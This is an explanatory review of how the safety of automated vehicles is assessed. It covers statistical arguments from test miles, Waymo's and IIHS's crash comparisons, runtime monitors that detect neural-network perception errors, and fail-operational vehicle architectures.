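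Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so automated vehicles would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to do this. More recent death rates give similar distances. The US road safety agency NHTSA puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, which gives 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives 294 million.

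Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45 per cent chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 272 million miles. One death raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.7, and the required distance to 431 million miles.

The distance needed grows much more if the vehicles are only slightly better than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a true death rate 20 per cent below the human one would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it is safer. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. Chance makes a count of 43 vary by about 6.6 (its square root), so the gap of 11 is only just large enough for 95 per cent confidence.

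### Credit for evidence from before the road test

The rule of three leaves out evidence from careful development, proofs and simulation. Bayesian inference can include this evidence in a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which is then updated with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape.

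Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever prior, among all those consistent with these beliefs, gives the least confidence in the vehicle. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work through an example with these quantities:

- p is the rate the vehicle must not exceed, here the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
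- ε is the developers' goal, a rate 100 times lower.
- θ is the assessor's confidence, before the road test, that the vehicle meets the goal.

For a test without deaths, the worst prior puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. The vehicle is then either only just as good as hoped or only just too dangerous, which makes the two cases as hard as possible to tell apart by driving. After n clean miles, Bayes' rule gives

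confidence that the rate is at most p = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for n gives

n = [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

If the assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the goal has been met (θ = 90 per cent), the vehicle needs 69 million miles without failure, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If θ is 10 per cent, it needs 476 million. The two methods require the same distance when θ is about 50 per cent, so a good process or a proof shortens the driving only if it raises θ above that level. When θ is 95 per cent, the formula requires no driving.

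The conclusion therefore depends on how the assessor justifies θ. CBI limits unjustified detail in the prior, but it provides no check on whether θ is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the record of similar systems and on a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. There is little evidence for the learned components themselves, because nobody has tied a given development process to a given failure rate and the proofs cover only small sets of inputs. An assessor who relied on that evidence alone could hardly defend 90 per cent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver.

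The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the developers' goal. As p approaches ε, the denominator approaches zero, so the required distance grows without limit.

A single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues' formula. They assume that no vehicle can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, which corresponds to one death in about 300 years of all driving in the United States. Once someone has died, the worst prior supposes that a good vehicle would have exactly this minimum rate, so the death is strong evidence that the vehicle is dangerous. Much of the increase comes from the chosen minimum. With a minimum of 10⁻¹², the distance would be about 920 million miles.

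### Clean miles in easy conditions

These calculations treat every mile as a separate trial, but failures can come in clusters. A car may make several mistakes in a row in thick fog, then drive for months before it meets such fog again. A long record without failures can therefore mean either that the vehicle is reliable or that conditions stayed easy.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends CBI to assessors who doubt that the trials are independent. If such an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, testing is futile, because even a failure-free record eventually lowers that confidence. A failure-free record can even give less confidence than one with a few failures, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. Developers can reduce the problem by spreading the test over seasons and places,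 which rules out the explanation that the car avoided failure only because conditions were easy that year.

### Missed dangers and false alarms in the log

Counting failures also requires a log that distinguishes between kinds of failure. Many automated vehicles have a safety monitor, a separate subsystem that checks the main system's planned actions and intervenes if they look dangerous. The monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and a log might record that it was wrong without recording which error it made.

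Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how much it matters whether the log separates the monitor's two types of error. Their assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. If the monitor never fails, separating the types makes no difference. Suppose it makes one error after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log gives the type of error, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence. If the log does not, about 10 billion appear to be enough.

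The assessor uses the worst prior in both cases, yet the less detailed log gives a result a thousand times more optimistic. When the log records a missed danger, the worst prior can be one in which a good monitor almost never misses a danger and nearly all its rare errors are false alarms. The miss is then evidence of a bad monitor. A log that combines the two types of error doesn't allow this inference. If the assessor can set a minimum only for the total error rate and not for each type, a single error of known type permanently removes all confidence.

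As a remedy, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor repeat the calculation for every combination of errors consistent with the log and keep the lowest confidence. For two errors of unknown type, the combinations are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each. The size of the effect depends on very small assumed minimum rates, as it did for a single death, and the numbers do not come from a real fleet. The calculation also adds the two error rates, although a missed pedestrian is usually far worse than needless braking.

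When the monitor brakes and no collision follows, a log can't show what would have happened without the braking. To separate the errors, analysts have to simulate that case, and the result depends on how they model the other road users.

### Expanding a fleet in stages

No company can drive 272 million miles before it carries its first passenger. In staged deployment, the company instead estimates how likely its fleet is to get through the next stage without a failure. Salako and Muhammad report that Bishop and colleagues have formalised this approach as "confidence bootstrapping". A small fleet drives first, CBI gives a lower bound on the probability that a limited further distance will be free of failures, and the company expands deployment as the bound improves.

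Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system practically never suffers a certain failure, and assumes the worst about the other 10 per cent. Before any driving, the probability that the next million miles will be free of the failure is at least 90 per cent. After one million miles without the failure, it is at least 97.4 per cent, and after ten million, at least 99.6 per cent. Given the initial 90 per cent, these bounds depend only on the ratio of past to future miles. If a fleet doubles its total distance at each stage, the risk of the failure in each new stage is therefore at most 2.6 per cent, as long as the failure has not yet occurred.

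The approach limits how many people are exposed to an undetected fault, but those who share the road with the first small fleet still face the highest risk per mile. It also assumes that the vehicles in the next stage are the same as those whose driving produced the record.

### What an update does to the old miles

Developers change their software often, and strictly speaking, a clean record belongs to the version that earned it. Zhao and colleagues examine a vehicle whose first version has driven the 69 million clean miles from their example. How far the new version must drive depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

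| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 |
| 99 per cent | About 19 million |
| 80 per cent | About 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, despite the old record. This is because the assessor was 90 per cent confident that the old version met a very strict goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. More old miles do not always help. Under the worst prior, an extremely long old record is the result of an exceptionally good old version, which the new one may not match.

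After retraining, 99 per cent confidence is hard to justify, because the network may make new errors and different errors may reach the safety monitor. A case-by-case regression test would provide some of the missing evidence, but only for the cases in the test set.

A change in driving conditions raises the same problem even if the software stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a vehicle that drives through a winter and then into summer, when rain and darkness are less common. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less than the one before.

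### Faster estimates and what they assume

Simulation can reduce the distance by concentrating on rare dangers. In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and then correct for it:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of simulated drives, and fᵢ is 1 if drive i fails and 0 otherwise. The conditions xᵢ occur with frequency p on the road and q in the simulation. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in thick fog in one of every 100,000 real drives and one of every ten simulated drives. Each failure in such a simulated drive counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. If 200 of 10,000 simulated drives fail in these conditions, the estimate is two failures per million drives. Observing 200 such failures on the road would take about 100 million drives.

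The estimate is accurate only if p is. If pedestrians step out in fog three times as often as the engineers think, the true rate of these failures is three times the estimate. The simulator also has to reproduce the failures that would happen in reality, which it did not always do in the experiments of Lambertenghi and colleagues. Finally, the simulation has to include every kind of condition that causes failures. If it omits one, the estimate is too low, and the engineers cannot tell this from the results.

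Scenario-based estimates make much the same assumptions. Engineers list the types of situation a car meets, such as a vehicle cutting in, then multiply the frequency of each by the probability of failure in it and add up the results. Any situation missing from the list adds nothing to the estimated risk.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed methods for reducing test driving, in a project funded by the car supplier Continental. They found that every method had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They quote a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much test driving as today's driver assistance. That suggestion cannot be based on a calculation from the acceptable risk, because such a calculation gives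 distances that no developer could drive.

### What the driverless fleets have recorded

Some fleets have now driven far enough to provide direct evidence. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. It excludes freeways and is weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most.

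| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Recorded by Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Crash that injures a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84 to 97) |
| Rear-end crash with an injury | 169 | 88 | 48% (36 to 58) |

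The counts in the first three rows are derived from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's counts and are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact. They show that chance cannot explain the reductions, but they do not account for errors in the comparison itself.

Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

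The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body financed by US insurers, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles and judged that police would probably have recorded 22 per cent of them. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 in 222 billion miles in the same areas, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, with an interval of about 60 to 76 per cent when allowing only for chance in Waymo's count. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher, but Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there, a distance in which human drivers would have about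 two crashes at the average rate for the four cities.

*Rise of the machines*, the study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into them 40 per cent less often. This is evidence against the suspicion that the cars avoid hitting vehicles ahead by braking so abruptly that vehicles behind hit them.

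Insurance claims are a third source of evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's vehicles had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The newness of Waymo's vehicles therefore explains little of the difference.

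### How fair are the comparisons?

Driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect for several companies' automated vehicles. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28 per cent of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, against 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless vehicles with people inside raised the 28 per cent to 44, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. These percentages measure the harm done once a crash has happened, not the number of crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag figures show a reduction similar to the one in its injury figures. That is a good answer for the overall result, but the injury figures probably still make the driving look somewhat better than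 it is.

Reporting also differs, because companies have to report even slight contact to NHTSA, while many human drivers never call the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which, if anything, understates those reductions.

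IIHS and Jang used crash descriptions supplied by the companies. Jang had a language model judge from the descriptions whether police would have recorded each crash. For 512 crashes, the company had named a police agency in a separate field, but the model judged 240 of these not reportable, nearly always because the description did not mention the police. Any count based mainly on these descriptions may therefore be too low.

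The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them. Its cars may be much safer than the average driver but have less of an advantage over a careful one. The comparison also leaves out freeways and includes little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's results also do not apply to other companies. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because no other company had published enough mileage.

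### Which claims the miles support

Waymo's record supports the claim that its vehicles, averaged over all software versions so far, have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the same city streets. None of the objections comes close to accounting for reductions this large.

The record does not support a similar claim about deaths. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 272 million miles that the rule of three requires. The national rate is only a rough benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes and gives no separate figure for them.

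Claims about the current software are even weaker, because Waymo pools data from all its releases to have enough of it. Suppose a release drives 30 million miles before it is replaced. If it has no serious crashes, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its serious-crash rate at 0.10 per million miles, about half the human benchmark of 0.21. If it has no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 10 per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate.

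These figures also cannot give a failure rate for a particular network, because they describe a whole vehicle, with its maps, overlapping sensors, safety monitors and remote staff, in traffic where other drivers also avoid collisions. A detector could miss many stop signs without causing a crash if something else compensated for the error each time.

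## Can the car detect that its network is wrong while it is driving?

When a neural network misses a stop sign, the rest of the car can compensate only if it detects the error in time. Testers can find such errors by comparing the network's output with human labels, but there are no labels on the road, so a safety monitor has to infer from indirect signs, many times a second, whether the output is right.

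### Why the network's own confidence is a weak alarm

Most networks already attach a confidence score to each output. A network that classifies signs first computes a raw score z for each of its m classes, and a formula called softmax converts the raw scores into confidences:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_m))

If three classes have raw scores of 5, 1 and 0, the softmax confidence in the first is 98 per cent. Raw scores of −5, −9 and −10 also give 98 per cent, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The confidences must also add up to 1. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*, point out that this can force a network to choose one of its classes for an object that belongs to none of them. Paterson and colleagues' sign classifiers did this when they classified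 a blank image as a speed limit.

When a detector misses an object, there may be no confidence score to check, because it has drawn no box. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether the highest confidence in a frame could still reveal that a lidar detector had missed something. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Using low confidence as the alarm gave 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because crowded frames contain more objects to miss and also more objects that the detector finds with high confidence.

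### Unfamiliar, wrong or dangerous

A monitor can check for inputs unlike the training data, for wrong outputs, or for wrong outputs that endanger someone. Much of the research covers only unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that the network is wrong about those and right about the rest.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show how that assumption fails. They brightened small photographs in steps and used a neural network to classify them. At the second of four levels, the images already looked unusual, but the network still classified 80 per cent of them correctly. At the fourth level, it classified 38 per cent correctly. It also misclassified 6 per cent of the unaltered photographs, although they came from the same collection as its training images.

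A wrong output doesn't always endanger people. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a network that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, which may not change what the car does. Missing a pedestrian who is crossing can be fatal. Whether a given mistake is dangerous can also depend on the car's speed and its distance from the object.

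Guérin and colleagues used two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images to calculate how many errors a perfect detector of such images would catch. The easiest sets contained objects from new classes, on which the network is always wrong. Even on these sets, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the errors, because the network made those errors on familiar images. The detector did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

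The share of errors made on familiar images would probably be much higher on the road, because nearly all images there are familiar. If one frame in 1,000 were unfamiliar, and the network were wrong on half of those frames and on 1 per cent of the others, a perfect detector of unfamiliar frames would catch only about 5 per cent of the errors.

### 36,000 decisions an hour

A monitor that checks ten outputs a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If 0.1 per cent of them are false alarms, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. To raise only one in 100 hours, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 3.6 million decisions. False alarms can also be dangerous, because emergency braking that triggers too often can lead to rear-end collisions (*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

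Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but catches fewer errors. Researchers often report results at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour for a monitor that checks the network ten times a second. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when a driver and an assistance system will hand control to each other, uses a more practical measure, the share of events caught at a fixed number of false alarms per hour. At one false alarm an hour, the best models caught between 2 and 28 per cent, depending on the type of event. Predicting handovers is different from detecting network errors, but monitors for network errors would benefit from the same kind of test.

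A persistence rule can reduce false alarms by requiring the score to stay above the threshold for several frames in a row. It helps less when false alarms come in runs, as they and missed signs tend to do. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, there are 36 false alarms an hour. If each has an 80 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame, they form about seven episodes, of which 64 per cent last at least three frames. Requiring three frames in a row therefore still leaves between four and five false alarms an hour. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, the same rule would cut the rate to one in a billion, or one false alarm in about 28,000 hours.

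Waiting for ten consecutive frames also delays the response by 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 12.5 metres.

### Uncertainty estimates and ensembles

Measuring how much a network's answer varies can improve on a single confidence score. In Bayesian deep learning, each weight has a range of plausible values instead of one fixed value, and the spread of the resulting outputs shows how uncertain the network is. Calculating this exactly is far too slow for a car, so engineers use approximations. The most popular, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off. If a pedestrian appears in only 11 of 20 runs, the detection is doubtful. An ensemble compares the outputs of several separately trained networks and treats disagreement as a warning.

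Like differential testing, both methods cannot detect a mistake that all the answers share, and the agreement then looks like certainty. Ferreira and colleagues write in the survey that the members of an ensemble need to be independent as well as accurate and numerous. Developers can make the networks less alike by varying their structure or the data.

Guo and Su (2026) point out in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* that engineers calibrate uncertainty estimates on data like the training data, so the estimates can remain too confident when conditions change sharply, which is when the car most needs them. The methods also take a lot of computation, since 20 runs need 20 times as much as one. According to the survey, the available approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical use.

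### Inputs unlike the training data

Other monitors examine only the driving network's input. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trained on the driving network's training images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the copy differs greatly from the original.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, obtained much better results with vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on very diverse images. They used such a model to convert each Cityscapes training image into a list of several hundred numbers, then fitted a probability distribution to these lists. A new image raises an alarm if its list is improbable under that distribution. For comparison, they also tested seven older scores computed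 from a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. The best combination of model and distribution gave these results:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC of the best older score | AUROC with the foundation model | Missed at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 0.80 | 0.95 | 16% |
| Artificial objects added to street scenes | 0.61 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0% |
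| Artificial rain | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2% |

The older scores varied greatly. GradNorm was the best of them for fog and rain but fell to 0.45 on the artificial objects. Energy, a popular score, stayed at about 0.5 throughout.

Even the foundation model often missed subtler changes. At the same false-alarm rate, it failed to flag 36 per cent of images with light artificial fog and 35 per cent of those with real rain. The artificial rain put drops on the lens, whereas the real rain was visible only in the scene. The model may therefore classify a wet road seen through a clear lens as familiar, even if the wet road causes the detector to miss the stop sign.

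The monitor also flagged practically every image in a set of Indian street scenes, so a car with this monitor could hardly drive in India. Yet the segmentation network, which had learned from Cityscapes, still had an accuracy of 63 per cent on these images, averaged over classes. When Keser and colleagues kept only the quarter of the images that looked most familiar, the accuracy rose to 65 per cent, and the average overlap between predicted and labelled regions rose from 44 to 49 per cent. Unfamiliarity evidently has some connection with errors, but discarding three quarters of the images improved the results only slightly.

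### Patterns inside the network

A monitor can also examine how the driving network itself responds to an image. Developers run the training images through the trained network and record the outputs of neurons in one or more layers. The monitor later compares the outputs for new images with this record. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) describes a simple version that stores each neuron's smallest and largest recorded output.

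In their example, two neurons give five pairs of values: (1.0, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5). The box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. An image that produces (0.9, 0.9) falls inside the box and passes, although no training image gave similar values. Wu and colleagues reduce the empty space inside the box by first grouping similar pairs and then drawing a separate box around each group. If the first two pairs form one group and the last three another, (0.9, 0.9) lies outside both boxes. Tighter boxes also reject more images that the network would have handled correctly.

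The choice of images for the record matters too. Rossolini and colleagues include only images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence. When Guérin and colleagues excluded misclassified training images from a box monitor, the share of errors it caught rose from 75 to 77 per cent on average, and precision fell slightly at most. Wu and colleagues draw separate boxes for correct and incorrect classifications. If a new image falls into both kinds of box, the monitor marks the output as uncertain.

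All these monitors can miss an object to which the network barely responds. If a pedestrian in dark clothes hardly changes the neurons' outputs, those outputs will look much like the ones for an empty road.

Yatbaz and colleagues tested how well activations reveal missed objects. They used a standard lidar detector and 6,019 test frames from nuScenes, a public dataset of real traffic recorded in Boston and Singapore. A frame counted as bad if the detector missed a road user, or misplaced one by more than three metres, in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car. This happened in 918 frames, or 15 per cent. Their monitor summarises the activations in each frame with simple statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and a small network uses the last four summaries to detect misses.

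The best version had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used one frame at a time. The table shows what this means in practice, with the last two columns calculated from the published rates and the mix of frames in the test:

| Bad frames caught | False-alarm rate on good frames | Alarms that are correct | False alarms an hour at ten frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% | 7,300 |
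| 80% | 50% | 22% | 15,300 |
| 90% | 64% | 20% | 19,600 |
| 95% | 76% | 18% | 23,200 |

At the last setting, the monitor flags 79 per cent of all frames, so a flagged frame is only slightly more likely to be bad than the average frame, for which the chance is 15 per cent. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism in its own right. They tested only one detector on one dataset, so other combinations may do better or worse.

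Even a perfect monitor would have raised an alarm in every bad frame, about 5,500 an hour, and many of those misses presumably had no effect on the drive. A useful monitor has to pick out the misses that do affect it.

### Checks over time and between sensors

Plausibility checks use knowledge about the world that the network's outputs may contradict. For example, real objects do not vanish and reappear, so a monitor can raise an alarm when a detection flickers from frame to frame. Other checks compare the size of a bounding box with the usual sizes for that part of the image, or the car's behaviour with rules from the highway code. These checks are easy to understand, but checking for flicker cannot reveal an object that the detector never finds or a false detection that stays in place.

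For networks that predict where other road users will go, time provides the correct answer, because a few seconds later the car can compare the prediction with what happened. Guo and Su use this to detect when a predictor has become unreliable. They divide the stream of prediction errors into blocks and calculate a distance D between the pattern of errors in each block and the pattern in the training data. A running total W then accumulates the evidence:

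W_new = max(0, W_old + D − ζ)

The allowance ζ cancels out ordinary variation, so W stays near zero in normal driving and climbs when the errors remain unusual. The monitor raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b, which makes this a more refined persistence rule. According to the theorems that Guo and Su adapt, the guaranteed limit on the detection delay grows only in proportion to b, while the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially with b.

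On three driving datasets, the method had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for two scores that judged each moment separately. Guo and Su simulated the changes in conditions by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors, so the results may differ for real snow or roadworks. The method is also slow because each block contains 50 errors, which take five seconds to collect at ten predictions a second. A car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in that time. The method can therefore detect that snow has made the predictor unreliable, but it is too slow to help when a child suddenly runs into the road.

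Comparing sensors can reveal an error within a single frame. If lidar measures a solid object where the camera network detects empty road, one of them is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues consider such checks very powerful, but only for tasks that involve geometry. Lidar can confirm that a sign is there, but simple distance measurements do not show whether the speed limit on it is 30 or 80.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes two monitors installed in a Volkswagen ID.3. The function monitor compares the objects reported by a camera network and a lidar network, but only within a "safe zone" around the car, calculated from its speed, steering angle and braking distance. This is a sensible way to concentrate on dangerous errors, because the monitor ignores a disagreement about a distant parked car. The anomaly monitor checks the camera image for unfamiliar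 objects or behaviour.

In a car park, the researchers put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network detected no vehicle, and the function monitor triggered an emergency stop when the box entered the safe zone. In the other scene, a person lay on the ground ahead. The anomaly monitor flagged this as unfamiliar and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception network with the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer flagged the scene.

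These two scenes show that the monitors can run in a real car and react to such cases. They don't show how often the monitors miss dangers or raise false alarms, and the second run repeated a scene that was already in the training data. The function monitor can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which network is right, because two networks cannot provide a majority. The full design switches to a simpler perception system after an anomaly, but Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested this step.

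A comparison cannot reveal an error if both sides lack the same information. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) warns that a check built on a network's own predictions of other road users inherits the limits of those predictions. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) gives an example from simulation. It adds safeguards to a network that plans a path from camera images, but they depend on a map derived from the same cameras. Without the safeguards, the planner tended to leave the road where the road's edge was missing from this map. With them, leaving the road still accounted for 38 of the 45 scenes that ended in an incident.

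### Does the verdict of 2021 still hold?

In the best-known negative result, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues concluded that the three monitors they tested were no more accurate than a random one (*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, 2021). One monitor rebuilds the input, one draws boxes around activations, and one, called ODIN, adjusts the confidence scores. All three monitored a small classifier with about 100,000 weights. The 79 test sets combined familiar images of traffic signs or everyday objects with new classes, noise, sensor faults, changes such as snow and fog, or deliberate manipulation.

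Each monitor's score is a correlation that is 0 for random alarms and 1 for perfect ones. When Belgian signs appeared among the familiar German ones, the three monitors scored 0.01, 0.23 and 0.03. The monitor that rebuilds the input was an exception for signs in heavy snow, where it scored 0.81 and caught 71 per cent of the altered images without a false alarm. But in heavy fog the same monitor scored −0.28, because it flagged 93 per cent of the unaltered images.

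Ferreira and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark harder for the monitors by setting every threshold using familiar data only. This is realistic, because developers do not know in advance what unfamiliar inputs the car will meet. But some of the poor results may come from the set-up. For ODIN, they set the threshold at the lowest confidence found on the training images, which should have let nearly all familiar signs pass, but ODIN flagged 99 per cent of them in the test with Belgian signs. The images also came in random order, so no monitor could use persistence.

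The verdict no longer holds for unfamiliar inputs, since Keser and colleagues got results far better than random on real driving images, at least when the change is large. It is no longer strictly true for wrong outputs either, but a monitor with an AUROC of 0.704 would still raise thousands of false alarms an hour if it had to catch even half of the bad frames. According to the 2024 survey, published results also conflict too much to show which kind of monitor works best.

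There is hardly any evidence on whether the car can detect dangerous errors. The relevant measure is monitor coverage, the share of dangerous situations in operation that the monitor detects and averts. None of these studies measures it on the road, and none reports how many dangerous errors a monitor would catch with at most one false alarm per 100 hours.

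## Which architectures keep a vehicle safe when a network fails?

Detecting an error helps only if the car can respond to it. A driver-assistance system can hand control back to the driver. A Level 4 system, which drives without human supervision inside its operational design domain (ODD), may have nobody in the driving seat. The response then has to come from the vehicle's architecture, which is how the vehicle is divided into subsystems and the rules for which subsystem controls the car.

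### Stopping a car takes a working car

Many machines are safe when they are off, so a factory robot, for example, can cut its own power when it detects a fault. But a moving car has to keep steering, braking and tracking the traffic until it stops. If it brakes gently from 100 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about nine seconds and 130 metres to stop. Engineers call a system fail-silent if it shuts down after a fault and fail-operational if it keeps working.

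Not every part has to be fail-operational. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), a study made with BMW, treats a silent failure of the drive unit as safe, presumably because a car without propulsion can still steer and brake. Steering, however, has to keep working when nobody holds the wheel. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) quotes the general rule that electronic parts without a mechanical fallback must be fail-operational.

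The goal after a serious fault is a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as standing at the roadside. To get there, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane, pulling onto the hard shoulder or continuing slowly to the next exit. Stopping in the lane needs the least working equipment, but it leaves a stationary car on a motorway. To reach the shoulder, the car needs a reliable view of the lane it has to cross.

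The right fallback manoeuvre depends on the road and on what has failed. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a guide from eleven companies including BMW, Volkswagen and Intel, lists minimal risk conditions separately for a traffic-jam pilot, a highway pilot, an urban pilot and a car-park pilot. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and how the car stops affect safety after a fault. It adds that engineers generally do not start from the manoeuvre and work out which sensors, computers, networks and power supplies it requires.

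As a last resort, the car can stop by carrying out a manoeuvre it prepared earlier, without using any new information about the road. This might work on an empty, straight road but fail on a bend in traffic. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, assume that it succeeds 85 per cent of the time, a figure not based on measurements.

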